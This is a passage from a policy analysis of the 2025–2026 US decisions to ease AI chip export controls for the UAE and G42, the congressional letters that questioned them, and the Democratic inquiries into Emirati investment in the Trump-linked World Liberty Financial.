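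The administration's broadest argument was that selling chips to partners strengthens American AI. In May 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called for a "partner ecosystem" and fewer restrictions. A National Security Council spokesperson told Axios that the United States could lead in AI and still keep its best chips from adversaries. Nvidia and Microsoft had made a similar argument against Biden's rules, which they said would push allies towards China.

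Officials also pointed to Emirati investment. The UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and under the May 2025 framework it was to match its own data centre projects with investment in American ones. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy caution that such headline pledges often include projects already under way. Congress could check the matching commitment more easily by comparing the two sets of projects, but only if the governments published what counted as a match.

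G42's security system is the most relevant answer to fears of diversion. According to Semafor, the company builds its UAE data centres only with hardware from Western countries, encrypts the computing systems and physically separates them from cameras and cooling equipment. It screens customers and visitors and does not let Chinese nationals work there. It also monitors computing use for signs that a customer is training a model large enough to raise security concerns. This monitoring matters most because it addresses remote use as well as theft.

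In February 2026 G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" an "assurance framework" that would track chips cryptographically and check end users. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about who was using G42's clusters, according to Combs, in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. He also called it a voluntary pilot. While G42 needed licences, BIS could have made such a framework a binding condition of them. The July rule removed that option for new shipments, although BIS could still take G42 off the approved list.

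By July 2026, the war with Iran had become part of the case for easing export controls on the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The rule also describes the UAE's export control system as effective and notes that the bureau keeps an enforcement officer there. Help in a war is a reason to reward a partner, but it is little evidence that chips in Abu Dhabi are safe from Chinese users.

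The UAE presented both decisions as signs of trust. In November 2025, its ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the two countries were setting a new "Gold Standard" for securing models, chips and data (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*, 2025). He welcomed the July rule as the product of "decades of deep and dependable" cooperation, according to Aletihad's *UAE welcomes US decision to ease export controls* (2026).

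### The August letters

Warren wrote to Lutnick on 5 August 2026. Her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cited a Politico report that the administration had overruled career staff who warned of security risks. It also quoted the Wall Street Journal's report that American intelligence had intercepted communications showing that China aimed to steal American technology through its relationship with G42. That would be evidence of China's intentions, though not of G42's consent. Warren asked seven questions:

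1. What analysis did Commerce do of the national security risks before it upgraded the UAE?
2. Why did the UAE enter Country Group A:5 without belonging to any of the multilateral export control regimes?
3. Did the Departments of Energy, Defense and State take part in the review, and did any agency object?
4. How will BIS prevent diversion of goods that no longer need licence applications and end-use documents?
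5. What analysis did Commerce do of the UAE's history as a transit point for controlled technology going to China and Iran?
6. What analysis did it do of the risk that entities linked to China's military or intelligence services would gain access to G42's chips?
7. Does BIS plan to add other countries from outside the control regimes?

The second question is well founded. The rule's table marks the UAE under A:5 but not under any of the four regimes through which governments coordinate their controls on weapons-related technology. Warren overstated G42's access when she said it would get "other sensitive U.S. technology" as well as chips without a licence, because the rule approves G42 only for advanced computing items.

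Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's ranking member, followed with a letter on 19 August (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They asked who had requested the change, whether other departments had signed off on it, and what the UAE had done to show that it no longer posed a risk. They also asked for the memoranda and intelligence assessments behind the decision, including any dissents, and the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls. They set a deadline of 2 September.

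They also asked whether Lutnick had discussed export controls on the UAE with the president's family or with World Liberty Financial, in which Sheikh Tahnoon had a stake. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified in July that he had not taken part in any such conversations, but he did not say whether Lutnick had.

Kamlager-Dove and Meeks wrote that Commerce had acted without a justification. Commerce did give several reasons in the rule, but little evidence for the central one, that the UAE can prevent diversion. The lawmakers' letter also wrongly links the UAE's former country groups with arms embargoes, which belong to a different group.

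As ranking members, Warren and Meeks each had a statutory right to see licence files, but neither invoked it in the August letters. Doing so might not have helped much, since they mainly wanted the administration's own analysis rather than the companies' applications. It is unclear whether Lutnick answered either letter.

Moolenaar has made no known public statement on the July rule, though he was still active on chip controls that summer. In June he praised the administration for blocking sales to Chinese companies outside mainland China, and in August the House Select Committee on the CCP published his request that Kessler confirm the rule on chip foundries was still in force. The UAE rule omits three measures he had sought a year earlier: a limit on computing power, location reporting and a requirement to keep model weights in the United States.

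### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restored some control over who uses the chips. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, "wherever located", if the exporter knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The restriction also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

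The new restriction covers data centres in the UAE, including G42's. BIS put it in part 744 of the export regulations, and under the July rule, being on the approved list does not override that part's licence requirements. G42 can therefore import chips without a licence to serve most customers, but needs one to serve large Chinese customers.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. By Nvidia's published specifications, fewer than 800 H100s are enough to reach it. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting one customer's work among them. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February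 2027 to get a licence.

This rule is similar to the ban on remote access that Moolenaar proposed in 2025, but less strict. Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts of computing power, BIS can license larger amounts case by case, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run. Enforcement depends on data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers. BIS says it may downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE could then lose its place in Country Group A:5.

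## Emirati money and the Trump family: the Democrats' inquiries

Democrats also asked whether Emirati investors had influenced the chip decisions by enriching President Trump's family. They focused on two transactions in 2025, both involving World Liberty Financial and companies linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman. All the members who signed the letters described here were Democrats.

### The two transactions

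On 31 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Tahnoon's lieutenants had secretly agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The buyer was Aryam Investment 1, a company associated with Tahnoon. According to Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, two entities of that name were set up about a week after Steve Witkoff, Trump's choice as Middle East envoy, visited the UAE and met Tahnoon.

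Of the first instalment of $250 million, about $187 million went to Trump family entities, one of them 70% owned by Trump, and $31 million went to entities affiliated with Witkoff, according to House Oversight Democrats (2026). The deal also gave Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, and Martin Edelman, its general counsel, two of the five seats on World Liberty's board. Eric Trump and Witkoff's son Zach held two others.

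In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer takes in a dollar for each token, invests the money as reserves and typically keeps the interest.

World Liberty owes a dollar to anyone who redeems a token, so it could not freely spend the $2 billion. It earns a return on the reserves for as long as the tokens stay in circulation, and Binance still held more than $2 billion of them in July 2025. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% return would bring in $80 million a year, of which the Trump family could claim about $30 million.

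World Liberty publicly announced the Binance payment. The terms of the 49% stake come mainly from the Journal's reporting, and neither side appears to have published the contract. World Liberty has not disputed the sale, but it told CNN that any suggested link to the chip decisions was "100 percent false", according to Raw Story's *Trump Jr.'s defense crumbles as 'remarkable non-answer' exposed in dubious $500M deal*. No public document records a promise of chips in return for money, so that part of the Democrats' case is an inference.

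### The ethics letters of 2025

The first inquiry came before the 49% stake was public. In September 2025 the New York Times reported that some of the same people were involved in both the chip negotiations and the Binance payment. Warren and Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, then wrote to the acting inspectors general of the State and Commerce Departments and the acting head of the Office of Government Ethics. They asked for an investigation of Witkoff and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser. The senators said the two men "may have aided a foreign power's effort to acquire U.S. technology" for personal benefit.

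The Hill reported that Witkoff worked on the chip deal while his family's company sought Emirati business, and that Sacks took part in the chip talks while having interests as a venture capitalist, but with an ethics waiver. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but a waiver can lift that bar, so Sacks's role may have been lawful even if he stood to gain. It is unclear whether he or any of the three offices answered the senators.

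In October, Adam Schiff of California and other Senate Democrats wrote to Witkoff. Fortune (2025) reported that Witkoff still owned World Liberty cryptocurrency and shares in an affiliate of the company.

Warren and Chris Murphy followed on 17 November with a letter about Witkoff's financial disclosure form. They sent it to David Warrington, the White House counsel, his deputy Scott Gast, and Eric Ueland, the acting head of the ethics office, according to Zengerle (2025), in *Senators press Trump administration over envoy's possible financial conflicts, letter says*. They raised three problems:

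- No ethics official had signed the form to confirm that Witkoff was complying with the law.
- The form gave 30 June 2025 as the date of his appointment and listed no earlier federal post, although he had represented the administration abroad since January or February.
- It did not show how much of World Liberty he still owned. The company had said in May that he was "fully divesting", and the White House said months later that he was still doing so.

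According to Sen. Chris Murphy, the senators wanted an explanation by 1 December, any ethics waivers, and any legal analysis of whether the Emirati investment was connected to the chip deal. The White House and World Liberty had already denied a connection. Witkoff's spokesman did not immediately comment, and no formal reply to the letter is known.

The charge in this letter is narrower than those in the others, but better supported. If Witkoff kept a financial interest in World Liberty while he worked on policy towards the UAE, he had a conflict of interest whether or not anyone traded chips for money.

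### The resolution and the requests for review

The Journal's report on the 49% stake prompted new inquiries. On 5 February 2026 Warren urged the Senate to pass S. Res. 598, which she had introduced with Slotkin, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Andy Kim of New Jersey. The resolution condemned the decision to export advanced chips to the UAE and called on Trump to reverse it. Trump denied knowing about the investment. Warren answered "Oh Please" and said Trump's own son had signed the deal, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026).

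Republicans controlled the Senate's schedule, and there is no known vote on the resolution. It would not have stopped any chip shipments if it had passed, though it would have embarrassed the president.

Warren and Kim also asked for a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of federal agencies that examines whether foreign investments in American companies threaten national security. CFIUS can negotiate safeguards, but only the president can block a deal, and here he would have been ruling on an investment in his own family's company. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so it is unclear whether it took up the request.

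Fifteen House Democrats, led by Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, wrote on 11 February to Duane Townsend, the acting inspector general of the Commerce Department. The signers included three more ranking members: Jim Himes of Intelligence, Robert Garcia of Oversight and Adam Smith of Armed Services. They asked Townsend to find out whether the stake had influenced the licences, whether the decision came from the White House or from Commerce, and whether officials had objected. They also asked whether BIS had followed its normal procedure, including timely referral to the other departments.

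The answers would show who made the decision and on what advice, so they could test the Democrats' suspicion better than further detail about the payments. But an inspector general at Commerce has no authority to investigate the White House. The members also overstated what had happened. They wrote that Trump approved 500,000 chips in May 2025, including 100,000 for G42, but that was a preliminary framework. G42's first licence, in November, covered up to 35,000 chips. It is unclear whether Townsend or any other inspector general opened a review.

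Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked World Liberty itself for 16 categories of records by 1 March, including its agreements with Aryam and any communications about export controls, according to Bankless. It is unclear whether the company provided any of them.

### The call for hearings and Kessler's testimony

On 23 June 2026 five Democratic senators asked their committees' Republican chairmen to hold immediate hearings so that administration officials would explain under oath what they had known about the payments and when. The senators were Warren (Banking), Ron Wyden (Finance), Dick Durbin (Judiciary), Gary Peters (Homeland Security) and Richard Blumenthal (Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations). None of the chairmen is known to have held such a hearing.

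Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July to discuss his budget, four days after the rule easing controls on the UAE took effect. Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked him about talks with World Liberty or the president's family. Kessler denied having had any himself but did not deny that Lutnick had, according to her *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests* (2026).

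Bill Keating of Massachusetts asked Kessler whether he had discussed the controls with Witkoff. Kessler declined to say, which is not evidence that the two had talked. This account comes from the Russian state broadcaster RT, in *US lawmakers question Trump's UAE AI chip policy change* (2026), so it needs checking against the hearing record. According to RT, the Wall Street Journal reported that American and Emirati officials denied that the investments had influenced policy.

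Kessler's prepared statement did not mention the UAE. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) said that his enforcement officials had more cases than they could handle. He asked for money to expand the unit from 299 positions to 669 and the number of officers abroad from 25 to 65. This staff shortage is a problem for the UAE rule, because once BIS stops reviewing sales in advance, it depends more on catching violations afterwards.

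### The ten policy actions

The Senate Banking Democrats' staff report, published in June 2026, makes the fullest case for a link. It lists ten actions taken after the investment that benefited the UAE. Most of them also have other possible explanations.

| Date | Action on the staff's list | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | CFIUS cleared G42's investment in the American chip company Cerebras | The review began under Biden |
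| 8 May 2025 | The Treasury announced a faster review for some foreign investors | The programme was not only for the UAE |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule | The withdrawal applied worldwide |
| 13 May 2025 | The State Department approved a $1.4 billion arms sale | Earlier administrations also sold the UAE arms |
| 14 May 2025 | The two governments reached a preliminary deal on 500,000 chips a year | Saudi Arabia also reached a chip agreement that week |
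| 29 May 2025 | The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its lawsuit against Binance | It had already dropped its case against Coinbase, an American exchange |
| 22 October 2025 | Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao | The direct benefit went to Zhao |
| 19 November 2025 | Commerce authorised up to 35,000 chips for G42 | Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same allowance |
| 22 January 2026 | MGX gained 15% of TikTok's American business | Oracle and Silver Lake, two American companies, took equal stakes |
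| 23 February 2026 | G42 announced its part in a State Department programme on AI supply chains | The State Department called G42's framework a voluntary pilot |

The order of events cannot show that the money caused the decisions. Tahnoon's company bought its stake before Trump took office, so anything his administration did for the UAE had to come later. The staff also counted only decisions that helped the UAE. A fairer test would include decisions that went against it, such as the first chip approvals of October 2025, which left G42 out. It would also include the administration's treatment of countries that had not invested in World Liberty. In December 2025, for example, the administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips even to approved customers in China.

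The two Binance entries, on the dropped lawsuit and the pardon, are also problematic. The staff describe Binance as based in the UAE as of December 2025, after both events. MGX gained from them as an investor in Binance, but Binance had its own reasons to please the Trump family. It had written the basic code for the USD1 stablecoin, and its founder wanted a pardon. If Binance chose USD1 for the MGX payment, the choice is weak evidence of what the UAE wanted.

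The details of the transactions are better grounds for suspicion. The buyer kept its stake secret, two G42 executives joined World Liberty's board while G42 was seeking chips, and Witkoff's family profited while he dealt with the UAE. These facts establish a serious conflict of interest, but they are also consistent with Tahnoon buying general goodwill without a promise of any particular decision. The staff concluded only that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a "pay to play" scheme.

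### The comparison with Humain

Humain, the Saudi AI company, received the same chip allowance as G42 on the same day, and no Saudi stake in World Liberty is known. The UAE may therefore not have needed a stake to get its licence, though the comparison is only a partial test.

But Saudi investors also had business ties to Trump's family. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, which owns Humain, had put $2 billion into the investment firm of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. Dar Global, a property developer with a Saudi parent company, licenses the Trump name for its buildings. In June 2026, Greg Stanton, an Arizona Democrat, questioned Secretary of State Marco Rubio about Kushner's and Witkoff's dealings with governments they negotiated with, according to Stanton's *Stanton Confronts Secretary Rubio Over Foreign Conflicts of Interest* (2026).

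The comparison with Saudi Arabia weakens the claim that the World Liberty stake was needed for the November licence, but it does not rule out that business ties helped both countries. The comparison holds only until July 2026, when the UAE received a trusted export status that Saudi Arabia did not. The stake could explain the difference, but so could the UAE's support in the war with Iran, which Commerce gave as a reason for granting the status.

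### The 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026) projected the Senate result that night, and PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) reported the House count on 22 November. The White House and World Liberty still denied any conflict of interest later that month, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026).

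From January 2027 Democratic chairs will be able to call hearings and, with their committees' majorities behind them, issue subpoenas. Meeks is set to lead House Foreign Affairs. If the party follows its usual practice of promoting ranking members, these members will also become chairs:

- **In the Senate:** Warren at Banking, Wyden at Finance and Blumenthal at the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.
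- **In the House:** Garcia at Oversight, Himes at Intelligence and Smith at Armed Services.

Durbin and Peters did not seek re-election, so other Democrats will take over at Judiciary and Homeland Security. Warren will also chair the Democratic Steering Committee, according to Stanton's (2026) Newsweek article *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*. That party post has no subpoena power. Kamlager-Dove, Slotkin, Kim, Van Hollen and Murphy will be in the majority but will generally need a committee chair's support to compel testimony about the stake.

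Meeks put ending the war in Iran at the top of his agenda and promised to continue investigating Nvidia, according to ABC News' *'This is only the beginning'* (2026).

Subpoenas may not bring quick answers. The administration can claim executive privilege over White House communications, and Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute an official held in contempt. World Liberty, a private company, cannot claim that privilege. But *Trump v. Mazars*, a 2020 Supreme Court decision, requires courts to weigh Congress's need for a president's personal financial records against the burden on his office, even when someone else holds the records. Trump could use that ruling to contest a subpoena for the Aryam contract and payment records.
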